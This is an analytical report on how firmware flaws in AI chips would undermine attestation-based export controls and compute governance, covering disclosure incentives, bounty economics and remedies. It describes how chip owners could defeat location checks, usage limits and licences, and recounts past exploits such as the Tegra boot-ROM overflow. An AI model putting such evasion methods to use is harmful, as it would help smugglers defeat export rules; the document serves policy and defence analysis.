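Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* advises vendors to have an early version of their firmware reviewed, so that they can fix any problems and publish a "minimal, clean" report. This is good for security, but it makes a clean report weaker evidence than it looks, because readers cannot tell how many flaws the reviewer first found. The article also recommends reviewing firmware against a set of requirements called SOLID, so that the report confirms compliance and not only that a review took place.

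Published SAFE reports include two from the firmware company AMI, for open-source server firmware. AMD's participation in the SAFE programme doesn't show that anyone reviewed its accelerators, and there is no sign of a public SAFE report on the security firmware of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

### Sound code or little scrutiny?

Limited access explains the short list of known flaws better than unusually good code does. After Google reviewed the source code of AMD's Secure Processor, AMD fixed 19 vulnerabilities. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's source code for 30 person-days and reported 26 findings. NVIDIA's own team, which presumably had the source, found 14 flaws in one desktop machine. Gu and colleagues had no source code for the GPU's firmware, and all the weaknesses they found were in traffic or memory they could observe from outside the firmware.

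NVIDIA's code may still be better than average. The company has its own team attacking its products, and it has written some security firmware in SPARK. But its Tegra chips had a serious boot-ROM flaw. Source-code reviews found flaws at AMD and in Caliptra, and a similar review of NVIDIA's FSP and SEC2 would very likely find some too.

Outsiders are most likely to find the next flaw in the GSP's firmware, because they already have copies of it but not of the boot ROM. If the files are readable, they can search them by hand or with a language model.

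## Which flaws would break which guarantees in AI chip governance?

NVIDIA built its GPU attestation for cloud customers and began using it for export control as well in late 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that non-US "neocloud" companies, which mainly rent out AI chips, will have to install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

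An export rule of this sort depends on certain facts about a chip, such as its identity or location, and relies on the chip to show them. The flaws in earlier sections would break some, but not all, of these governance guarantees.

### Proposals that rely on the chip

In January, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed "on-chip governance mechanisms". These secure mechanisms, in the chip or the hardware around it, would let a government change its export rules through a software update. The research institute RAND made a similar proposal that year. In December, another CNAS report (2024) recommended public funding for research into such hardware. It also suggested exempting chips with defined security features from new export restrictions, to give companies a commercial reason to build them.

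*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The paper estimates that a firmware update could add this to existing chips within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* adds the idea of selling chips in fixed sets, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

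*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research funder ARIA, introduces a more ambitious idea, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a FlexHEG as a tamper-proof box that holds the AI chip and a small supervising processor, which watches every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count calculations, limit dataset size or check a licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building FlexHEGs through new hardware, retrofits or firmware changes. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the main benefit to be in agreements between countries, because the processor could produce verifiable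 claims about what a chip has done and will do.

### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to becoming law would require much less. As introduced in 2025, it would have required location verification before export, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a less strict version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

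*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June by the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be an inspection at the buyer's site, a location check based on network timing, or a periodic attestation. Here an attestation is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a report signed by a chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An exporter might therefore comply without relying on any code in the chip.

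The June text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need new hardware. Two years after the law takes effect, the department would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including any new vulnerabilities they might introduce and the cost of defeating these mechanisms at scale.

By early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland's sources said congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill with minimal changes.

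### What Fleet Intelligence signs

NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a program that customers install on their own servers. It collects signed measurements from each GPU and has NVIDIA's attestation service check them, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper GPUs, so the inventory of Hopper GPUs depends on what software on the customer's server reports.

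Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA's software estimates location from GPU data and network delays. The signed evidence that NVIDIA describes consists of measurements, so the GPU does not seem to sign the location estimate.

Customers could decline NVIDIA's monitoring software at launch, so Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. The new requirement partly answers that criticism. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

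### Objections to required mechanisms

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is a strong objection to licences that can stop a chip. Someone who found a flaw in the licensing system might be able to shut down everyone's computers, including those in hospitals and laboratories, and a flaw in mask ROM would be permanent. The objection is weaker against signed reports, because they can't switch anything off and NVIDIA's GPUs already produce them.

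NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip of 1993 as an example of a danger to users. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to recover the key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the field that gave the government access. A user could find a false field that passed the check and keep the encryption while shutting the government out. Because this flaw undermined the government's guarantee of access, a regulator has at least as much reason as a chip owner to worry about bugs in a required mechanism.

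According to Eastland, an industry group that includes NVIDIA had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence has weakened that argument for rough location estimates, but not for tamper-proof ones. NVIDIA has also objected to hidden trackers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes it as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

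*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) favours on-chip controls but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could target a single point of failure in a firmware-based design. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each checking for authorisation, so that an attacker would have to disable many blocks instead of one. But identical blocks would share any logic error, so the design defends much better against physical tampering than against a bug in the authorisation check.

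*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports from on-chip mechanisms would let honest owners show that their chips had not reached a restricted buyer, which could make compliance cheaper.

### Five guarantees and the code behind them

| Guarantee | The claim that must hold | Code it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and inventory | Chip N made this signature, nothing else could have made it, and every chip on the list answered | Boot ROM, key derivation, signing code, the verifier's certificate checks |
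| Location | Chip N was within a stated distance of a known server at a stated time | The same code, plus the code that answers timed requests and the server's timing software |
| Firmware version | Chip N started version V, and nobody has altered the running firmware since | The code that measures each boot stage, plus all firmware that reads outside input |
| Reports of use | Chip N did the stated amount of work, and the report leaves nothing out | Counters, the firmware that reads them, and storage that keeps the count through a restart |
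| Limits and licences | Chip N will not exceed its limit without a valid licence | The licence parser, its signature check, a clock or counter, and the code that restricts the chip |

A location check relies on the speed of signals. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance by fibre = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

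A reply after 8 milliseconds over optical fiber means the chip is at most 800 km away. A radio link can be about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,200 km. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

The chip's processing time also loosens the distance bound. Intel's firmware TPM took about 130 milliseconds to sign, which would add 13,000 km. The verifier can subtract a known signing time only if it is sure that the owner cannot speed up the chip. In a better protocol, the chip replies very quickly and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

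Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule from 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. These developers can use the chips without moving them from the location named in the licence.

Unlike the other guarantees, limits and licences have to work even when nobody is asking for a report. They also need some measure of time. A chip without a trustworthy clock could let a licence expire after a set amount of computation, but then the counter that tracks computation has to be secure.

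### When the owner is the attacker

A cloud customer worries about attacks by the provider, a hacker or another customer. The provider could attack the machine, but it would lose business if customers found out. Under an export rule, the regulator needs protection from the chip's owner, who may have bought the chip to break the rule.

A chip's owner can open the machine, keep it offline, refuse updates and work on it for years. Ordinary severity scores rate a flaw as less serious if exploiting it requires physical access or administrator rights, but the owner starts with both. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks, so AMD may decline to fix a flaw that would be among the most serious for a regulator. The owner also has little reason to report the attack, since it does them no harm.

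The money at stake can pay for a serious effort to defeat a control. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises an American indictment alleging that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. No court had ruled on these allegations, but they indicate how much a buyer might spend on such an effort and still profit.

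### Flaws against guarantees

The table assumes a careful design, in which hardware holds the identity key and the main firmware can use the key but not read it. "Fails" means an owner could get a false claim accepted or exceed a limit. "Silent" means the evidence stops arriving but no false evidence replaces it.

| Flaw | Identity | Location | Firmware version | Use reports | Limits | Could a verifier notice? | Repair |
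|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | Silent | Silent | Silent | May have gaps | Depends | Yes, but not the cause | Update |
| Memory disclosure without keys | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | No | Update |
| Attestation key disclosed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Rarely | New key, if the chip can make one |
| Code execution in updatable firmware | Holds | Depends | Only the start-up version holds | Fails | Fails | Only if the version is known to be faulty | Update, and block the old version |
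| Code execution in ROM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No | New chips |
| Chip accepts wrong signatures | Holds | Depends | Depends | Fails | Fails | If the report contains a hash | Update, unless the check is in ROM |
| Session-authentication error | Holds | Holds | Holds if signed | Holds if signed | Depends | Rarely | Update |
| Verifier-side parsing error | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Yes, by rechecking stored evidence | Patch the verifier |

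A chip that stops reporting could be broken, offline, crashed or in another country. Huizenga's text allows the Commerce Department to require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A known crash bug would give a dishonest owner a plausible excuse during that time. If a restart wipes the use counter, the next report will also be too low. Designers of usage limits must decide whether a chip keeps running when its licence code crashes. If it stops, anyone who can trigger the crash can disable the chip, but if it keeps running, the limit no longer applies.

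**Memory disclosure** can be disastrous for a cloud customer because the leaked memory may contain the customer's data. It doesn't help a chip's owner make a false claim unless the leak includes keys, but it may expose firmware that is normally encrypted, which the owner can then search for a worse flaw.

If a chip's key is disclosed, anyone with a copy can sign any report the regulator asks for, and a timed request will measure the distance to the copy instead of the chip. The verifier may notice if the same chip appears to be in two places. Limits enforced through licences still hold, because a licence carries the regulator's signature, which the chip's key cannot produce. But if the regulator grants licences based on past reports, someone could use a false report to obtain a genuine licence.

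If an attacker can run code in updatable firmware, the start-up measurement stays correct but does not reveal the attack. Usage counts and limits fail if this firmware handles them. Location checks can still work if the timed reply depends on the hardware key, because no code can make a signal travel faster. If firmware alone prepares the reply, the attacker controls it.

If a flaw allows code execution in ROM, nothing the chip signs afterward is reliable, and any workaround in a later boot stage helps only if the owner installs it.

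**If the chip accepts invalid signatures**, it could load altered firmware or obey a forged licence. If the attestation report contains a hash of the firmware, the verifier will see an unfamiliar value. If it contains only a version number, as with AMD's microcode in EntrySign, the verifier may not detect the change. A forged offline licence is even harder to detect, because the chip may never report which licence it used. Location verification depends on the timed reply, for the same reason as with updatable firmware.

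**Session errors** don't make a chip's signed reports untrustworthy, just as the SPDM mode-switch flaw didn't compromise signed measurements, but they may compromise unsigned reports. They also break limits on the chip's use if an authenticated partner is allowed to change those limits, because the chip could mistake its owner for the regulator.

A verifier that misreads certificates might accept a report from a chip that does not exist. This flaw puts every chip's report in doubt, but one patch to the verifier fixes it for all of them. If the verifier's operator has kept the original evidence, it can run the patched verifier on that evidence to find past forgeries.

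A rule that uses both attestation reports and on-chip limits has some protection against disclosed keys and verifier errors, because the limits keep working. It has much less protection against a firmware or ROM flaw, which can defeat both.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a rule covers 100,000 chips of one design, and owners who want to cheat hold 2,000 of them. Each chip signs its reports with its own key, and the verifier accepts only one report per chip number.

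An owner who extracts one key can falsify reports for only one chip, or 0.001% of the fleet, if the verifier checks chip numbers. With an anonymous scheme like Intel's EPID, the owner might be able to use one key to falsify reports for many chips.

The owner could repeat the extraction on each chip. The voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor took up to three hours per machine. If a similar attack worked here at the same speed, 2,000 chips would take up to 6,000 hours, or 25 days on ten workbenches running day and night. The work would be slow and could damage expensive chips, but a large smuggling operation could absorb the delay and losses.

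Finding a design-wide flaw takes an owner the same effort whether they use it on one chip or 2,000. Other owners could use it too, so the verifier has to doubt all 100,000 reports, even though most are accurate. If the vendor publishes an update and 90% of the chips receive it, the other 10% remain unpatched.

| What went wrong | Doubtful reports before the update | Doubtful reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
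| One permanent key stolen | 1 | 1 |
| One key stolen, but keys change with the firmware | 1 | 1 until the verifier rejects the old version, then 0 |
| Firmware flaw that exposed no keys | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Firmware flaw that exposed permanent keys | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| ROM flaw with no workaround | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Dishonest owners have a reason to refuse the update, so their chips could make up a disproportionate share of the 10,000 left unpatched. If these owners installed updates as often as everyone else, 200 of their 2,000 chips would remain unpatched. If they all refused, all 2,000 would, and the update would have removed 90% of the doubtful reports without removing any of the false ones.

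The verifier can reject the old version, which forces those owners to update or explain themselves. It would also reject at least 8,000 chips whose owners are honest but slow to update. A regulator therefore needs to decide beforehand how long owners have to update and what happens to chips that aren't updated in time.

### Checks that do not depend on attestation

Network timing checks depend partly on a trustworthy key, which shows that the reply came from a particular chip. Without one, they still give a rough location for whatever computer answered, which can expose a careless owner whose server replies from the wrong country. According to rebuilding.tech, timing checks could start soon using features of existing chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research.

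An inspector can count chips and read serial numbers without trusting their firmware. Inspections also work well with attestation that has only partly failed. In the fleet example, 2% of the chips belong to cheating owners. For a 95% chance of picking at least one of those chips, an inspector choosing chips at random needs a sample of n, where:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 149

If all 2,000 are among the 10,000 unpatched chips, they make up 20% of that group:

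0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 14

The version report cuts the inspector's work by about 90%, as long as patched chips cannot be faked. Real inspections are more complicated, because an owner's chips are usually all in one building, which the inspector needs permission to enter.

The indictment that Exame describes alleges that the accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors could expose a replica by asking each machine for a fresh signature during the visit, unless the attacker had the genuine chip's key.

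Staffing is another constraint. The Congressional Budget Office expects the export bureau to need ten more full-time employees under the bill to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That leaves little time for visiting data centres, so exporters and the companies they hire would probably do most inspections. NVIDIA already checks some customers' sites after shipment.

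Sales records show who received a chip and whom to question when it turns up elsewhere. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a case in which Bloomberg reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The discovery did not require any chip to report its location, but it came only after the servers had reached China.

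Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs on Southeast Asian routes in trade data from 2022 to 2025. The scheme in the indictment allegedly moved about 38 times as much in a few weeks. The figures cover different goods and routes, but the gap suggests that trade data capture only a small part of the traffic. Licences are also a poor guide to where chips are. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then.

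Outside checks do little to verify firmware versions and chip use or to enforce limits. An inspector with the right equipment could copy the firmware from a board's flash memory, but this wouldn't show what the chip was running the day before. Electricity bills can be used to estimate roughly the most a site could compute, but not to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. No outside check can make a chip obey a licence. If attestation failed completely, officials would have to work harder to enforce a rule against diversion, such as the Chip Security Act, and would miss more cases. They could still enforce it, but an agreement built on FlexHEG limits would have no comparable fallback.

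## Who would report a flaw when the chip's owner gains from keeping it?

In the fleet example, the vendor could publish an update only because somebody had told it about the flaw. For most products, vendors learn of flaws through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and they agree on a publication date, often 90 days away, to give the vendor time to prepare a fix.

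Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as users. People who practice coordinated disclosure accept this because users want the fix and can protect themselves by installing it. Under a rule on AI chips, some of the users are the attackers. They would rather not have the fix, and they have little to gain from telling the vendor about a flaw they find.

### The TPM disclosure of 2022 and 2023

The TPM length-field flaws are an ordinary case, in which everyone involved wanted them fixed. Quarkslab sent its report to VMware and Microsoft on 24 November 2022 and told CERT/CC the next day. It set publication for 28 February 2023, because makers of TPM chips would probably need more time than software companies to fix them.

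By 2 December, more than 1,600 vendors could read the report on CERT/CC's portal, up from 43 the day before. CERT/CC had opened it to all registered vendors because computer makers wanted to alert companies in their supply chains. Quarkslab warned that a leak was now much more likely. Three days later, information about the flaws appeared on the public bug tracker of a China-based Linux distribution, which removed it at CERT/CC's request.

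Google also revealed the flaw when it published its fix in the Chromium OS source code on 1 December. Quarkslab noticed the fix on 16 December. Google agreed that the code was public but said this did not break the embargo. When Microsoft and VMware asked for a later publication date, Quarkslab answered that the fix was already public and a delay would be difficult.

CERT/CC and the Trusted Computing Group disclosed the flaws on 28 February as planned, and Quarkslab published the technical details on 14 March. VMware still expected its own fix in April. Google at first refused a reward, saying the flaws did not affect its products. Quarkslab pointed to the fix in Chromium OS, and Google's Chrome programme then awarded $20,000.

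The bug-tracker leak came 85 days before the planned publication. If the flaws had been in a regulated AI chip, a dishonest owner could have exploited them throughout that time. Some of the 1,600 vendors might have owned such chips themselves, since server makers and cloud companies buy them too.

### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo's Switch console, released in 2017, runs only software Nintendo has approved. Many owners wanted to run their own programs, and some wanted to play pirated games. A flaw in the boot ROM of the console's NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip, CVE-2018-6242, let them do both.

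Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traced the flaw to the ROM's code for USB connections. A computer can ask the chip for its status, and the answer should be two bytes long. The request also states a maximum length, which can be as high as 65,535 bytes. For some requests, the ROM used this maximum as the length of its answer:

What the code copied: length requested

What it should have copied: the smaller of length requested and length available

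The copy could overrun its buffer and overwrite the stack. Someone could then run their own code before the chip locked access to the keys in its fuses, so the flaw compromised the whole root of trust. Exploiting it requires physical access, according to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, but a console's owner has that.

Temkin belonged to ReSwitched, a group of hobbyists who wrote software for the console. She reported the flaw to NVIDIA and planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or earlier if another group released it first. A group called Team Xecuter was already advertising a product that seemed to use the same flaw. Kotaku Australia quotes Temkin as wanting to reduce the sellers' profits.

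She told The Register that she published on 23 April, after another group had made the flaw public (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018). A second hobbyist group, fail0verflow, published its own version. It had given Google 90 days' notice, which Android Authority says would have ended on 25 April.

Many people had found the flaw by then. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* says it was so obvious that several people had discovered it independently. Nintendo Switch Brew's *Switch System Flaws*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki, names five people or teams and adds "many others".

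Nintendo could not fix the flaw in consoles it had already sold. The factory can burn small corrections to the ROM into a Tegra chip's fuses, but another fuse, burned before the product ships, blocks further changes. Shaikh reported in *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack* that newly made consoles were immune, while well over 15 million older ones remained vulnerable.

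Cisco also sold products with the Tegra X1. Its software update permanently disabled the chip's recovery mode, which left the faulty code in the ROM but stopped attackers from reaching it (Cisco, 2018). Unlike many Switch owners, Cisco's customers had good reason to install the update.

Like the owners of a governed AI chip, Nintendo Switch owners had physical access, plenty of time and a reason to defeat the vendor's restrictions. But the hobbyists who found flaws in the Switch gained from publishing them, because they earned credit and other people wrote software for the unlocked consoles. A company evading an export rule gains only by keeping the flaw secret.

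Some Switch flaws stayed private for much longer. The wiki lists one in a separate security processor found in all Tegra chips. Its finders discovered it in late 2018 but did not publish it until January 2021, even though at least three people or teams had found it independently.

### Phone jailbreaks and the mining limiter

Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing Apple's restrictions on what it can run. In 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, which uses a boot-ROM flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X, and no update can repair it. Most other jailbreaks have used flaws that Apple could repair, and many users refused updates to keep their phones jailbroken. Owners of governed chips would have the same reason to refuse updates.

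The comparison with public iPhone jailbreaks fails because Apple could download and study them, whereas a chip owner with 2,000 GPUs doesn't need to share its exploit. Private exploit sales are a closer match. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium said a team had won its $1 million prize for a remote iPhone jailbreak, which Zerodium wanted for its own customers.

NVIDIA has already tried to limit what its chips compute. In 2021 it began selling graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they detected Ethereum mining, because miners were buying cards NVIDIA wanted gamers to have. Within weeks NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit from one model. In 2022 a hacking group that had stolen about a terabyte of NVIDIA's data threatened to publish a way around the limit. The group said it wanted to "help mining and gaming community", according to AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten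 to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*.

Like a usage limit on an AI chip, the mining limiter cost owners money every day it worked. But miners broke no law by bypassing it, so they could discuss their methods openly. An export rule adds penalties, which deter some owners and make the others more secretive.

### How large would a reward have to be?

A simple model compares what an owner gets from reporting a flaw with what it gets from silence. The owner reports if:

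R > V × (1 − p)

Here R is the reward, V is the flaw's value to the owner if it stays secret for the year, and p is the chance that someone else reveals it that year.

Suppose an owner has 2,000 chips and evading the rule is worth $10,000 per chip per year (both figures are invented). V is then $20 million. The best-known estimate of p comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND. It uses data on more than 200 exploits (working attacks) that a private group had collected over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

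$20 million × (1 − 0.057) = $18.9 million

A company with thousands of chips would need a reward of about $53 million to report a flaw that could stay useful for three years. Someone who owns a single chip would report for any reward above $9,430. An ordinary bounty can therefore work for a researcher with one chip but not for such a company.

The formula assumes that reporting a flaw destroys its value. Flaws in the Switch kept their value because finders could publish them and keep using them on consoles that nobody could repair. A verifier for AI chips could respond to a published ROM flaw by rejecting the whole generation of chips, so the owner would lose a great deal even without a repair. But if a chip runs on an offline licence and never reports to anyone, its owner could keep using a published ROM flaw, much as Switch owners did.

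### How often do two people find the same flaw?

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found higher rates than RAND did. The rates are not strictly yearly, but using them in the model shows how much the disagreement affects the result.

| Estimate | Share found by others | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.7% | $18.9 million |
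| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | $17.5 million |
| Herr and colleagues, Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% | $15.6 million |

The choice of estimate hardly changes the conclusion, because even the highest one leaves the owner a 78% chance of keeping the flaw secret. A $20,000 reward would be enough only if p exceeded 99.9%.

Unlike the other study, Ablon and Bogart's looked at flaws that a private group kept for use, and counted how many became public. They suggest that such groups may look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report what they find. Their dataset is closer to the case of an owner who keeps a flaw, but it is small. Over the full 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public, though the yearly figure varied widely.

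Exploits in the RAND data lasted 6.9 years on average, longer than the five or six years over which large cloud companies usually depreciate a server. An owner could therefore hope to use a flaw for a chip's whole working life.

Neither study covers security firmware in AI chips, and both predate the language models that now find flaws at scale. Those models probably raise p for firmware that anyone can read, but they raise it much less for a boot ROM that nobody outside the vendor has extracted.

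### Finders with nothing to hide

Most owners in the fleet example are honest, and they want flaws repaired because they lose business to competitors who cheat. Cloud customers want repairs too, and a regulator benefits from research that helps protect those customers, such as *TEE.fail*. Many people who might find a flaw in identity keys, measurements or certificate checks would therefore gain from its repair.

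Far fewer people have a reason to report flaws in the code that enforces usage limits and licences than in the code that cloud customers rely on. No cloud customer needs a chip to slow down when its licence expires. A flaw in the enforcement code harms only the regulator, so the people most likely to study that code closely are the ones it restricts.

### Which laws affect disclosure?

Since 1 September 2021, China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities have required any company that supplies a network product there, including hardware, to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in the product within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage, but don't require, other finders to tell the state. They also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

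A Chinese owner could therefore lawfully tell NVIDIA about a flaw, but not CERT/CC or the US Commerce Department. If NVIDIA supplies that chip in China, it might then have two days to inform the ministry, long before a repair is ready. Later in 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after an Alibaba engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about the serious Log4j flaw and the company did not promptly tell the ministry. Researchers in China still report flaws to NVIDIA, which has acknowledged two Tencent teams for doing so.

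In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking a technical protection that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is copyrighted, so decrypting it can be illegal. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has granted a renewable exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. It protects a researcher who decrypts the firmware of a GPU they bought, but it might not cover a smuggled one. The exemption doesn't require researchers to report what they find. It also doesn't cover selling tools for breaking these protections, and in 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser of Team Xecuter to 40 months in prison for his part in selling such tools.

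Governments also keep flaws for spying. In the US, several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if others rarely rediscover flaws and the flaws remain usable for a long time, agencies acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. But Herr, who had estimated a higher rate of rediscovery, told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovered flaws from the government's stock might account for up to a third of the unpatched flaws that attackers were caught using each year. The abstract of the revised version omits this estimate.

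A flaw in AI chips would put two US interests in conflict. An intelligence agency might want to keep the flaw secret if it gave access to foreign data centres, while the Commerce Department would need it fixed before it could trust the chips' reports. A government whose companies bought the chips would have the simpler choice of telling only those companies about the flaw.

### Remedies and their costs

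NVIDIA offers rewards mainly for flaws in software. Its general disclosure programme covers all its products but pays nothing. NVIDIA's terms also forbid publication without its written consent, exclude people in countries under US sanctions, and rule out attacks that need physical access to a victim's computer. It is unclear whether that last rule applies to owners who attack their own machines. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced a separate paid programme that covers tools such as the CUDA libraries. *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty*, an entry in a third-party directory, lists rewards of $150 to $15,000.

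Larger bounties would attract more independent researchers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that the value of a report depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw before the vendor does. For a governed chip that likelihood is high, but smuggling costs the vendor little, so the regulator has more reason to pay. It could aim the reward at an owner's employees, who usually see little of the $20 million. If ten employees know about the flaw and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

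1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Very large rewards for reporting flaws could tempt an engineer at the vendor to plant one and have a friend report it. Employees in China would break the country's 2021 rules on vulnerability disclosure by reporting an unpublished flaw to a foreign regulator.

A paid review before sale avoids the owner's incentive to keep a flaw, because the reviewers don't own the chips. The vendor can also still change the ROM at that stage. NCC Group's review of Caliptra produced 26 findings in 30 person-days, which costs little compared with the rewards above. But the vendor usually chooses the reviewer and controls what becomes public. A regulator could instead hire the reviewer and read the full report.

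Vendors could also publish their firmware, which would let many more people look for flaws, including dishonest owners with large budgets. Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference in how long flaws stayed secret in open and closed source code, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. Publication is safest before the vendor commits the ROM to silicon, because a flaw found then can still be repaired.

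Since 2020, Apple has lent selected researchers special iPhones that give deeper access, on condition that they report the flaws they find. An AI chip maker could do the same with development boards that allow tracing. If a board went missing, a chip owner could use it to develop attacks, so the boards should have their own keys, which verifiers would reject.

Requiring owners to install updates, with the verifier rejecting old versions, would remove a flaw even from the chips of owners who want to keep it, unless the flaw lets them fake the version. Honest owners may object that compulsory updates let a vendor or government change what their chips can do. The requirement also depends on the vendor fixing flaws promptly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* describes a later Tegra flaw that NVIDIA had not fixed by its finder's deadline, which was 98 days after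 he reported it.

Penalties for concealment change the model most. If an owner who hides a flaw faces a $100 million fine and a 10% chance that officials can prove it, the expected fine is $10 million. The reward needed to persuade the owner to report then falls from $18.9 million to $8.9 million. With a 20% chance of proof, the owner is better off reporting the flaw even without a reward.

But officials would have to prove that the owner knew about the flaw, and a company could avoid knowing by telling its engineers not to look. A badly written penalty could also frighten researchers who need a few weeks to confirm a finding, so the law would need a grace period for anyone who reports. Foreign owners may be beyond the law's reach. A regulator can refuse them further exports, but that works only while they still want to buy chips legally.
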